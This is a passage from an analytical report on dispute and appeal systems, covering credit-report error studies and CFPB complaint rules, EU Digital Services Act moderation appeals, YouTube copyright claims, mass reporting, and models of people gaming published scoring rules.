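The best evidence on how the ordinary procedure performs comes from a study that the FTC published in 2012 and followed up in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015). The researchers invited people at random from a list of 174,680 supplied by the three bureaus. Two pilot studies had shown that people with low scores were less likely to take part and more likely to have errors in their reports, so the researchers sent them more invitations and offered them \$75 instead of \$25. In total, 1,001 people took part.

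A study associate went through all three credit reports with each participant by phone. When a participant spotted an error that could affect a credit score, the associate drafted a dispute letter, which the participant signed and posted. The letter looked like one anybody could copy from the FTC's website, so the bureaus couldn't tell it came from a study. At least eight weeks later, the researchers pulled the disputed reports again and had FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores, rescore any that had changed.

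| Result | People | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged a potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

Scores changed for 129 people, rising for 120 and falling for 9. More than half of the changes were smaller than 20 points. The changes that matter most are those that moved 5% of people to a better risk tier, because lenders use tiers to set terms. These people might have got a cheaper car loan. Only 37% of those who disputed got every change they asked for.

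A year later the FTC's researchers pulled new reports for 202 of the 206 people whose reports had changed. In two cases (1%), an entry the bureau had removed was back. One was a debt in collection, which had cut the person's score from 607 to 576 and did so again when it returned. Both people said nobody had told them the entry was back. In an earlier government survey of nearly 1,600 consumers, 13% of those who had got an entry removed said it came back. The FTC's figure is more reliable because the researchers compared the reports directly, though with only 202 people the true rate could be as high as 3.5%.

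### Does a change prove an error?

The FTC counted an error as "confirmed" when a participant alleged it and the bureau changed the report. This is a weak test because bureaus delete whatever nobody can verify. A bureau may have changed an entry because it was false, because the lender missed the deadline, or because deleting it was cheaper than checking it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose people dispute 1,000 entries, of which 600 are wrong. Lenders fail to answer in 20% of cases, so the bureaus delete 120 wrong entries and 80 accurate ones by default. When lenders do answer, they admit 70% of the remaining errors, or 336, and wrongly agree to change 5% of the remaining accurate entries, or 16. In all, the bureaus change or delete 552 entries, 96 of which were accurate, and leave 144 errors on file.

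In the FTC study, the bureaus changed 864 of the 1,561 disputed entries whose outcome the researchers knew, or 55%, the same rate as in the example. But a perfect procedure would also change 55% if 55% of the disputed entries were wrong, and we can't tell from the study which case applies. The study's rate does depend less than most overturn rates on who chose to dispute, because the researchers invited people at random and helped them file.

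Deleted entries almost never reappeared, which is some evidence that they were wrong. A lender that had merely missed the deadline on a valid debt could certify it and have the bureau put the entry back. But the lender has to notice the deletion and think it worth the paperwork, and it may not bother for an old debt that it has already written off.

The follow-up interviews suggest that people often dispute accurate entries by mistake. Of 78 participants who had said that a loan or card account wasn't theirs, the researchers reached 51, and 14 of these now recognised the account or thought that it might be theirs after all. That is 27% of the people reached, but the FTC reports it as 18% because it divides by all 78. These people were volunteers going through their reports with a researcher, so they had no obvious reason to lie. It's easy to forget a shop card or not to recognise the name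 of the bank behind it. The contractor that ran the interviews suggested cutting the study's count of "not mine" accounts by about a quarter.

The procedure left other errors uncorrected. The researchers also interviewed 121 people who had at least one disputed entry that the bureaus left unchanged. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau was right and 84 still thought that something was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up, mostly because the entry didn't seem important enough or they didn't have time. Of the 121, 49 said that they had never heard back from the bureau, although some may have thrown the letter away.

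The 21% is best read as the share of people whose reports change when someone helps them file disputes. The share whose reports contain real errors is probably similar, because wrongly deleted entries and wrongly kept ones partly cancel out, but it could be several points higher or lower.

### The flood of complaints

People who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company. The company has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it needs longer, and reports whether it gave the person any relief, such as a corrected entry. Credit-reporting complaints rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2025, when they made up 88% of all complaints the CFPB received, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). They more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

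The 5.8 million complaints came from fewer than 5.8 million people. Since 2017 a person has been able to name up to four companies on one form, and the CFPB counts a complaint for each. Someone who complains about the same error at all three bureaus is therefore counted three times.

In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB blamed the large number of complaints on credit-repair firms that use the complaint form as a business tool, social media influencers who urge followers to file, AI tools that act on people's behalf, and new businesses that raise scores by disputing accurate entries. It gave no figures for any of these. The National Consumer Law Center blames the bureaus, arguing that if a fifth of consumers have errors in their reports, that is 40 million people, so a small rise in the share who complain produces an enormous number of complaints. If one in 25 of those 40 million people complained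 about all three bureaus, they would file 4.8 million complaints.

But it doesn't explain the increase. The Center itself says that later surveys found about as many errors as the FTC did, so errors can't have multiplied 38-fold since 2019. More people must be filing, and filing more often. Easier filing would bring in both honest and dishonest users, and the total doesn't show how many there are of each.

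The Center also points out that companies flagged only about 3% of credit-reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from an unauthorised third party. That figure includes only what companies detected and chose to report. A firm that files in a client's name without disclosing its role may escape notice, and a filing the client permitted is authorised even if the debt it disputes is real. The 3% is therefore a poor measure of how many complaints were false.

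### The 2026 countermeasures

On 27 January 2026 the bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association, asked the CFPB to make its complaint process harder to abuse. About a week later the CFPB added three warning pages before its complaint form. They tell people to dispute with the credit bureau first and to wait 45 days, the longest a reinvestigation can take. People must then attest that they have done so and that their complaint is true.

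The CFPB went further on 24 June, with what the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor called one of the most significant revisions since the complaint system opened in 2011. People who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. The CFPB also plans to check postal addresses, and is considering letting bureaus send back complaints from people who haven't disputed with them first or who appear to be abusing the system. In August it announced that it would stop publishing people's own accounts of their problems (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). By September, Gerstner (2026) was warning readers in *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints* that filing took more steps.

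The National Consumer Law Center objects that the law doesn't require people to dispute with a bureau before complaining to the CFPB. The Fair Credit Reporting Act supports this, since it requires the CFPB to forward complaints from people who appear to have disputed already but doesn't forbid it to accept others. The Center reads the statute that created the complaint system as having no such condition either.

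The rule also doesn't fit many complaints. In 2024, 30% of credit-reporting complaints were about improper use of a report, such as a company looking at it without permission. In these cases, there may be no entry to dispute. In 2025, nearly 16,000 people complained that they had trouble submitting a dispute or finding out about one by phone. These people can't easily show that they disputed first, because their complaint is about trouble with the dispute process.

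Even when a person has disputed, the bureau may have no record of it. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) reports that about 90% of people who complained about errors or poor investigations said they had already disputed with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this for about 37% of such complaints and TransUnion for about 30%, while Experian's figure was at least as high as the consumers' own. The three bureaus hear from similar people about similar problems, so the gap probably reflects differences in record-keeping more than in consumers' honesty. If bureaus could reject complaints with no earlier dispute on record, the bureau with the worst records could reject the most.

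Asking people to dispute first is still reasonable, because the lender holds the records and the reinvestigation has a deadline. For the requirement to be fair, the bureau would have to issue a receipt for every dispute, including those made by phone or post, and the CFPB would have to accept the receipt as proof. When the CFPB first began forwarding these complaints, it had a stricter rule that required a tracking number, but it dropped the rule because some people had lost theirs or had struggled to file at all.

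The warning pages are the weakest of the measures. A program can easily click through three pages and tick a box, but a worried person may read a warning in capital letters and give up. The Center estimates that the pages take honest and dishonest users together about 300,000 hours a year, assuming a minute for each page. Verifying a phone number does more to slow bulk filing, since a firm needs a supply of numbers, and it takes most people a few seconds.

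The trade association asked for limits on the number of complaints from one phone number or internet address, which the CFPB's June statement didn't include. The Center replied that people in the 22% of households without home broadband may file from a library or a shelter, and that a victim of identity theft may need to complain about dozens of companies. A limit on complaints about the same entry would reduce repetition without blocking people who share a connection or victims of identity theft.

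Publishing people's accounts gave outsiders a way to check who was right about abuse. A few hundred people describing the same mistake can expose a faulty system even if they are unrepresentative. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, an account of the change, ProPublica data reporter Jacobs (2026) says that reporters and federal investigators used the complaints to spot problems. The CFPB is right that the accounts offered "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences", so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

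### Real abuse, or an excuse not to investigate?

While the CFPB was tightening the rules for consumers, two of the three bureaus became much less likely to help them, according to ProPublica's analysis of CFPB data up to 23 February 2026. Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax showed no similar decline.

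ProPublica links the drops to the weakening of the CFPB. The agency's new acting director, Russell Vought, ordered a stop to nearly all of its work in February 2025, and it then froze investigations and dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion. Days before the change of government, Equifax had agreed to pay \$15 million and reform its dispute process under a legally binding order that runs for years. All three bureaus faced the same surge in complaints, but Equifax, with its order still in force, kept giving relief.

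The bureaus offer another explanation. Experian says that many complaints are illegitimate and that it investigates all legitimate ones. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to another internal channel. Credit-reporting complaints rose from 2.7 million in 2024 to 5.8 million in 2025. If complaints about Experian grew at the same pace, every additional one was bogus, and Experian treated the rest as before, its relief rate would have fallen from 20% to about 9%. Even such extreme abuse can't explain a rate below 1%. It could explain the halving of TransUnion's rate, although that decline began only in the summer.

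According to Experian's own reports, about nine in ten people who complained about errors or poor investigations in 2024 and early 2025 had already filed a dispute with the company. Experian therefore can't blame most of these complaints on people skipping the ordinary procedure.

The bureaus have changed course like this before. In 2021 all three closed most complaints with an administrative response, a category meant for cases that a company can't act on. In January 2022 the CFPB criticised them for using "speculative criteria" to dismiss complaints as the work of third parties, and that year all three went back to answering most complaints on their substance. The regulator's attention seems the likelier cause, since complaints can't have turned from mostly bogus to mostly genuine within months.

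Fraud labels are just as uneven. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected fraud, and a single credit bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, made more than 90% of those returns. Many people complain about all three bureaus on one form, so fraudsters are very unlikely to have targeted one bureau that much more than the others. Either that bureau treats honest people as frauds or the other two miss a great many fraudulent complaints.

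None of this shows that the higher relief rates were right. A bureau under threat of a fine may delete accurate debts to keep its relief rate up, and Equifax may have done so. Companies also define relief differently, as the CFPB learned when it asked them. Complaints closed with relief rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025, which the CFPB mentions as a sign of more corrections. But they fell from about 48% to 36% of all credit-reporting complaints, and neither the count nor the share shows how many of the corrected entries were wrong.

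Some people do abuse the system, since the default rule and the four-day block both reward it, and the surge is too steep for errors alone to explain. But a bureau avoids the cost of investigating a complaint by labeling it abusive, and the pattern across bureaus and years suggests that at least some bureaus take advantage of this when nobody is checking. The CFPB could test both explanations by taking a random sample of the complaints that each bureau refused, returned as fraud or granted, and comparing the disputed entries with the lenders' original records. If most of the 420,000 returned complaints were false, the other bureaus would need better fraud checks, and if most were genuine, the bureau that returned them would owe those people an investigation.

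## Content-moderation appeals: internal review, outside review and misuse rules

Unlike most credit-report disputes, a dispute over a deleted post is usually about judgement and may involve the person who reported the post. Either that person or the poster may be lying. The most detailed public figures on such disputes come from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

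### What the DSA requires

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons that gives the facts, the rule or law that the user broke, whether the platform used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 23 large services and finds that many statements left out the use of automation or the ways to challenge the decision. Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints under the DSA in 2025, and according to heise online's *DSA Report*, they were mostly about poor explanations for suspended accounts and removed posts.

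Article 20 requires each platform to run a free online complaint system for reconsidering its own decisions. Qualified staff must supervise the reviews, so software can't decide them alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The nine certified bodies charge users little or nothing and normally have 90 days to decide. Their decisions don't bind the platform, but it must cooperate in good faith. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of reports and complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones.

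In December 2025, a photographer in Czechia who takes artistic nudes asked an outside body to review Facebook's removal of a picture in which the nipples were blurred. The reviewers found that it complied with the rules of Meta, Facebook's owner, and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

People can also complain when a platform refuses to remove something they reported, so both sides can dispute a decision, unlike in the channels for loans and benefits. Few people complain about refused reports inside the platforms, though. Only 5,782 of the 489,532 complaints that YouTube received from EU users in the first half of 2025 came from people whose reports it had turned down, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). Someone who has lost an account has far more reason to complain than someone who saw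 an offensive comment.

### How often platforms reverse their own decisions

Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million (European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026)). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, according to the total of platforms' reports in Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but published no outcomes.

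Reversal rates range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN. Differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain much of that gap, although Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate. YouTube's rate had been 56% in the first half of 2025. Google said most of those reversals concerned limits on advertising income, which it expects to reverse often. YouTube's systems restrict a doubtful video first, and its creator then asks for a closer look, so the appeal completes the original assessment. The fall to 9.6% probably reflects a change in what YouTube counted, since the number of complaints rose from 0.5 million to 7 million at the same time.

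### Outside bodies and default decisions

Users took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. One of the busier bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit in Dublin that started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. When the Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the post and checks it against the platform's rules. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the Centre may find for the user without seeing it, which it calls a default decision.

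Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The Centre had decided 10,285 of these by the end of March. It saw the content in 2,907 cases and ruled for the user in 1,714 (59%) of them. The other 7,378 were default decisions.

Let $d$ be the share of disputes decided by default, all for the user, and $r$ the share of reviewed disputes that the user wins. The headline overturn rate is then

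$$d + (1-d)\,r.$$

With $d$ at 72% and $r$ at 59%, it is 88%. If the platforms had been right in every case the Centre reviewed, it would still be 72%.

| Body and period | Decided without the content | Found for the user, all decisions | Found for the user, reviewed cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, to August 2025 | 52% | 77% | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 72% | 88% | 59% |
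| User Rights, 2025 | 66% of content restrictions | 84% | 72% |

The 77% comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025*, which covers 1,565 decisions and overlaps with the later report. If only the outcomes of reviewed cases had changed between the two reports, the headline figure would have risen to 80%. More defaults account for the other eight points of the increase.

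The same thing probably happened across the EU. The Commission reports that outside bodies overturned 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Maynard counts 6,641 of 7,770 decisions (85.5%) against platforms. Platforms are unlikely to have become that much worse within months, but the Centre began issuing default decisions in large numbers in August 2025, when its monthly output jumped from 110 decisions to 818.

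User Rights, a body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those it reviewed on the merits. These figures come from an article by Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*; Eder and Russo work for User Rights. In cases about restricted content, User Rights based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user.

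Even the rates for reviewed cases aren't error rates. The Centre's 59% combines 52% for posts that platforms removed, 63% for posts that they left up, and 35% for suspended accounts. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three campaign groups that monitor hate speech and won 68% of the time. Without those cases, the overall rate would be about 54%. Some reversals are also differences of opinion. Meta had found no violation in a French post telling people who don't identify as strictly male or female to see a psychiatrist. The Centre recommended removing it, based on Meta's stated principles and the reasons it gives for its hateful-conduct policy.

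Another reason for caution is that platforms pay a fee for each dispute and users choose where to file, so a body that often rules in users' favour could attract more cases and income. The Centre sets its fees to cover costs, which limits this incentive, and the published figures don't show that any body has acted on it. Sending the same cases to several bodies could test for such bias.

### Why defaults press platforms to answer, and how weakly

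Under the default rule, a platform that stays silent loses the dispute. Otherwise it could win any dispute by withholding the post, because nobody could show that the removal was wrong. Platforms must also publish how many outside disputes they had, how these ended and what share of the decisions they carried out. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, adds that the DSA lists following these decisions among the ways a large platform can reduce the risks it poses to society. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, so has an interest in the argument. Regulators have stronger tools. According to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), the Commission has already issued preliminary findings on the accessibility of reporting and appeal systems, and breaches can cost a company up to 6% of its global revenue.

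Yet the pressure is much weaker than in US credit reporting, where the law makes a bureau delete an entry that nobody verifies. A platform that loses by default can leave its original decision in place. It still pays the Centre's fee for deciding the dispute, but it avoids the work of finding the post. The Centre says that the share of cases in which platforms send content has stopped growing. The problem is worst for account suspensions, where platforms supplied enough information for a review in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

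Most users in the other suspension cases got a decision in their favour and nothing else. Some of them probably deserved to lose. If the reviewers would have sided with 35% of them, as they did in the suspensions they could examine, about 3,250 of the roughly 5,000 default wins went to people who had been rightly suspended. The true number could be quite different, because platforms may have sent the posts mainly when their case was strong.

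Platforms differ widely in how often they follow the decisions. User Rights found that content ended up as it had recommended almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% of the time at Meta. Those figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and cases where the platform gave in at the start. Complainants got what they asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta. Google reports that outside bodies fully reversed 65 of its decisions in the first half of 2025 and that it carried out none of those reversals. The three campaign groups received more than 1,000 decisions from the Centre, which knows of only a handful that platforms followed.

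Non-binding decisions also give dishonest users little to gain. Someone whom Meta suspended for running scams can file a free dispute and will very probably win by default, but Meta will very probably ignore the result. If default decisions were binding, the scammer would get the account back, and the system would be open to the same abuse as the identity-theft block in credit reporting. Making them binding would be safe only if platforms could reliably produce the evidence. In some cases platforms tell the Centre that they can't locate the post, and KPMG found that auditors had criticised platforms for cutting off access to disputed content or account data too early. Platforms would first have to keep each removed post, and the reason for removing it, until the deadline for disputes has passed.

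User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before anyone rules on the case. Such reversals settled 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases without the work of a ruling, though the share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another.

### Copyright claims on YouTube

In a YouTube copyright dispute, each side can exploit the other's failure to respond. Approved copyright holders, such as record labels and film studios, give YouTube reference copies of their works. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with these copies and claims any video that matches. The copyright holder can then take the video's advertising income, block the video or just track it. In 2025, copyright holders chose the income for over 90% of claims.

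An uploader can dispute a claim, but the dispute goes to the claimant, who has 30 days to release or uphold the claim. If the claimant doesn't answer, the claim expires, as YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains. An uploader who loses can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to drop the claim or file a formal removal request, which takes the video down and puts a penalty, called a strike, on the uploader's channel. If the uploader files a counter-notice, YouTube restores the video unless the claimant goes to court.

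YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, and uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51% (TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). Uploaders won 67% of these disputes and 75% of the appeals they filed after losing. About one claim for every 1,200 disputes (10,698 in total) reached the last stage, and fewer than 1% of those claims led to a lawsuit.

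Uploaders therefore overturned about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. As with the Medicare Advantage appeals, neither this share nor the 67% is an error rate, and many uploaders won because nobody opposed them. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, claimants typically release the claim or fail to respond in time.

A dishonest claimant can profit because few people dispute claims. Suppose a firm with Content ID access claims 1,000 videos that it has no rights to, each earning \$10 in advertising. If 10% of the uploaders dispute and all of them win, the firm still keeps \$9,000. YouTube tries to prevent this by restricting access to Content ID. It had approved 7,626 copyright holders in 2025, and it reviews whether they still need the tool. But anybody can request a removal through its web form, and 295,531 copyright holders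 did. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of these requests to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. Uploaders contested about 267,000 web-form removals, or 9.9%, which implies a total of roughly 2.7 million. If the number of requests was similar, more than 160,000 were probably false.

Uploaders can also cheat by posting a copied film, disputing the claim and hoping that the claimant misses the 30-day deadline, just as a debtor may hope that a lender will. This is even more likely to succeed at the last stage, because claimants almost never sue. Most people don't get that far because they risk a strike and have to sign the counter-notice under penalty of perjury with a real name and address. An honest teacher who used a short clip lawfully may find those risks just as frightening, so the small number of final-stage disputes doesn't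 mean that claimants were right in the other cases.

### Mass reporting

People can also send abusive reports in bulk, and AI has made this easier. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, handled 838 unusable copyright reports from a firm called Enforcity in the second half of 2025 (Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026)). The reports were AI-generated and concerned material that Automattic didn't host, and Enforcity kept sending them after Automattic had repeatedly explained this. Automattic suspects that such firms earn money for each report, valid or not. Google Search received over 5 billion copyright removal requests in 2025, mostly from automated senders, and according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, many were for pages Google hadn't indexed. Requests to remove something that isn't there don't directly harm authors, but somebody still has to process them.

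Reports about real posts can do more damage. Google received 930,825 reports of defamation on Google Maps in the first half of 2025, presumably mostly about customer reviews. It processed about two-thirds of all its legal notices for Maps without human involvement, usually within a day, and took 919,363 actions against content it judged illegal. One notice can lead to several actions, so this isn't an acceptance rate, but it suggests that reporting a review often works. A café owner who calls an honest one-star review defamatory may well get it removed, and the customer then has to notice and complain. A rival who posted fake one-star reviews can also complain about their removal and hope that whoever handles the complaint is careless. Automattic also sees lawyers and individuals cite EU law to demand the removal of supposedly defamatory posts, and it is often hard to separate opinion from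 fact in these cases.

Groups of users can also agree to report the same post, hoping the number of reports will get it taken down. Suppose a reviewer wrongly removes a lawful post 2% of the time. If 50 people report the post and the platform reviews each report separately, with independent mistakes, the chance that at least one reviewer removes it is 64%. If the platform combines the reports into one review, the chance stays at 2%. An automated system that treats the number of reports as evidence would make things worse, because the group could then influence the assessment itself. The transparency reports that platforms publish under the DSA don't separate coordinated campaigns from ordinary user reports, so they can't show how common this is.

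A platform also can't recognise abuse by volume alone. The three campaign groups filed more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up. Slovakia's digiQ won 84% of its reviewed cases, many about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed. After a Champions League match in March 2026, another group filed hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, and the Centre found for it in all 20 it had reviewed. These groups differ from Enforcity in how often they were right. The DSA applies the same idea by letting regulators name "trusted flaggers", expert organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. They have played a tiny part at Google so far, sending 28 of the roughly 1.7 million notices it received in the first half of 2025.

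### How platforms use Article 23

The DSA requires platforms to consider the number of unfounded filings, their share of everything the person filed, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, what the person intended. This protects groups like digiQ, but platforms have to track each person's record, and some don't. KPMG reports that auditors gave a negative opinion on the suspension of abusive filers in 25% of audits, up from 15% a year earlier. Some platforms had no technical means of tracking repeat offenders or no working system of warnings, and others couldn't show that they had judged each case individually.

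By Maynard's count, platforms reported 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, of which 1,516,915 were at YouTube. They reported only 438 for unfounded notices, the DSA's term for reports of illegal content. Maynard concludes that platforms suspend far more people for junk appeals than for junk reports. They probably do suspend more, but the YouTube figure almost certainly doesn't count people. YouTube received about 7 million complaints in that period, and 1.5 million repeat offenders filing just five each would have exceeded that total. In its previous report, Google said that YouTube doesn't restrict users' ability to complain, and separately listed 114,362 suspended *appeals* about advertisements on YouTube. The later figure may count the same thing under a different heading. KPMG found that auditors had criticised several platforms for failing to break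 down their suspensions properly.

The suspension figures for unfounded notices look too low. Google suspended 67 people for repeatedly filing unfounded legal notices in the first half of 2025, when it received 1.7 million notices. People who do this are harder to catch than people who file unfounded appeals, because an appeal comes from the account the platform acted against, whereas a notice can come from anyone with a new email address. As a result, platforms may enforce Article 23 mostly against people disputing decisions about themselves, even though a false notice harms somebody else and a false appeal often only wastes a reviewer's time.

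Google says it usually sends a written warning before suspending someone for abusive notices. During the suspension, which lasts up to six months, it closes the person's requests without reading them and sends an automatic reply. The person can appeal the suspension only by post. Genuine reports also go unread during that time, which matters if the person was careless rather than dishonest. Google Shopping suspended 40,355 users for unfounded complaints in the same half-year, and reversed its decision in 73% of the complaints it ruled on. With so many reversals, some of the suspended sellers may well have had a valid complaint later, but Google doesn't say how many.

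Google Maps prevents repeat complaints by letting users complain about each decision only once. This doesn't punish anyone, and a person who loses one dispute can still complain about later decisions. But someone who forgot to include their best evidence doesn't get a second chance.

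## Deciding how much to tell people about their score

To dispute a score, people need to know something about it, such as which facts the operator used or where it set the cut-off. The same knowledge helps people with accurate scores get better ones, so an operator has to decide how much to reveal before it opens a dispute channel. Researchers have modelled how people respond when they know the scoring rule, and have measured some of these responses in Kenya and Colombia.

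### What people do when they know the rule

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could choose among applicants by counting the books in their homes. Once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce the model that most later work builds on.

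In the model, the operator publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects people according to their data $x$. A person who knows the rule can submit different data, $x'$, at a cost of $c(x, x')$. If being accepted is worth $g$, the person chooses $x'$ to maximise

$$g \cdot f(x') - c(x, x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. So people leave their data alone if the rule already accepts them, or if the cheapest change that would get them accepted costs more than $g$. Otherwise they make that change. The operator expects this, and picks the rule that will be most accurate after everybody has responded, judging people by their original data.

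Suppose that people with a true score of 60 or above are qualified, that acceptance is worth 10 units, and that faking one point takes 1 unit. There is one person at each score from 0 to 99, and anyone who would break even by faking does so. If the operator sets the cut-off at 60, the ten unqualified people from 50 to 59 fake their way up to it and get in. If the operator moves the cut-off to 70, a person at 59 would have to spend 11 units to gain 10, so no unqualified person fakes a score. But the people from 60 to 69 must now spend between 1 and 10 units to get the acceptance they already deserved.

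| Cut-off | Unqualified people accepted | Cost to unqualified people | Cost to qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

People spend 55 units in total at each of these cut-offs. Raising the cut-off shifts the bill from the unqualified to the qualified.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost of acceptance for a qualified person the social burden. With the cut-off at 70, it is 55 units divided among 40 qualified people, or about 1.4 each. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any cut-off that is more accurate than the one an operator would choose if it ignored gaming also increases the social burden. The most accurate cut-off is therefore the most burdensome one worth considering, and they argue that operators should often settle for something in between.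 In the example, a cut-off of 65 gives up half of the gain in accuracy but saves qualified people 40 of the 55 units. An aid organisation working after a disaster would have good reason to compromise in this way, because the people who qualify for help are the least able to deal with extra hurdles, but money spent on false claims can't help them.

A stricter cut-off also produces wrong rejections that a dispute about facts can't fix. Someone who scores 63 on honest data, unaware that other people pad their applications, will be rejected even though their file has nothing to correct. Their complaint is about the cut-off, so, as with robo-debt, it has to reach someone who can change the rule.

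Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a rule that is nearly as accurate as possible for some kinds of cost. These include any case where each state of a person's data has its own price, as a shelf of 100 books does. The problem is computationally intractable for costs in general. They also tested their method on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little. However, they had to assume the spammers' costs, and an operator using the model has to estimate them.

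### When faking costs some people more

Suppose there are two groups, each with one person at every score, and members of the second group must spend 2 units to fake a point instead of 1, perhaps because they have less money for coaching or less free time. With 10 units to gain, they can climb only five points. If the cut-off is 70, the operator wrongly rejects second-group members who start at 60 to 64. If it lowers the cut-off to 65, it judges everyone in the second group correctly but accepts unqualified members of the first group who start at 55 to 59.

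No single cut-off is right for both groups. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that, under any cut-off the operator could sensibly choose, everyone wrongly accepted is from the group that can raise its scores more easily, and everyone wrongly rejected is from the other group. In the example, the operator makes five mistakes at every cut-off from 65 to 70. An operator that loses money on wrong acceptances but not on wrong rejections will choose 70, and all five mistakes will then be wrong rejections of people in the second group. Separate cut-offs would solve the problem, but operators often can't tell who belongs to which group, or can't lawfully use that information.

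Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the second group's costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the operator has set the cut-off at 65 and then pays half of the second group's costs, so that everyone pays 1 unit per point. It can now raise the cut-off to 70 and make no mistakes. A second-group member at 64 used to pay 2 units to be accepted and now pays 6. Qualified members of the first group also pay more, and its unqualified members no longer get in, so only the operator is better off.

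Milli and colleagues looked for similar effects in 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. So when a lender raises its cut-off to guard against gaming, the burden of reaching it grows faster for creditworthy Black borrowers than for creditworthy white ones, even if raising a score by one point is equally hard for everybody. The scores are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed how hard they are to raise, and the data don't show anyone gaming them. The result shows which borrowers a stricter cut-off would burden most, but not that lenders need one.

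### Cheap to correct, expensive to fake

In these examples, raising a recorded score from 55 to 65 costs the same whether the new figure is true or false. A dispute channel can separate the two. Let $h$ be what it costs an honest person to get a true error corrected, and $m$ what it costs somebody else to fake the same correction. As before, the reviewer grants a fraction $s$ of the honest disputes and $f$ of the dishonest ones. Only honest people will file if

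$$h < s \cdot g \quad \text{and} \quad m > f \cdot g.$$

In Shavell's solution, $h$ and $m$ are the same fee, which has to attract honest people and deter the rest. An operator that can make them differ has much more room. **Correcting a true error should be cheap, and faking one should be expensive.**

Making faking harder also helps people who never file a dispute, because the operator doesn't have to raise its cut-off as much. If faking a point took 5 units instead of 1, nobody would gain by faking more than two points. The operator could set the cut-off at 62, and qualified people would spend 15 units in total instead of 55.

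People can also raise their scores honestly. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can either cheat or improve, as a student can either copy answers or study. Improving takes more effort but tends to raise the score further. A cut-off strict enough to be out of reach for cheats, but within reach for people who study, leads some unqualified people to study. The model assumes that everyone is able to improve and that anyone who tries becomes qualified. These assumptions are reasonable for an exam but don't fit an insurance claim, because a claimant can't improve the facts of an accident.

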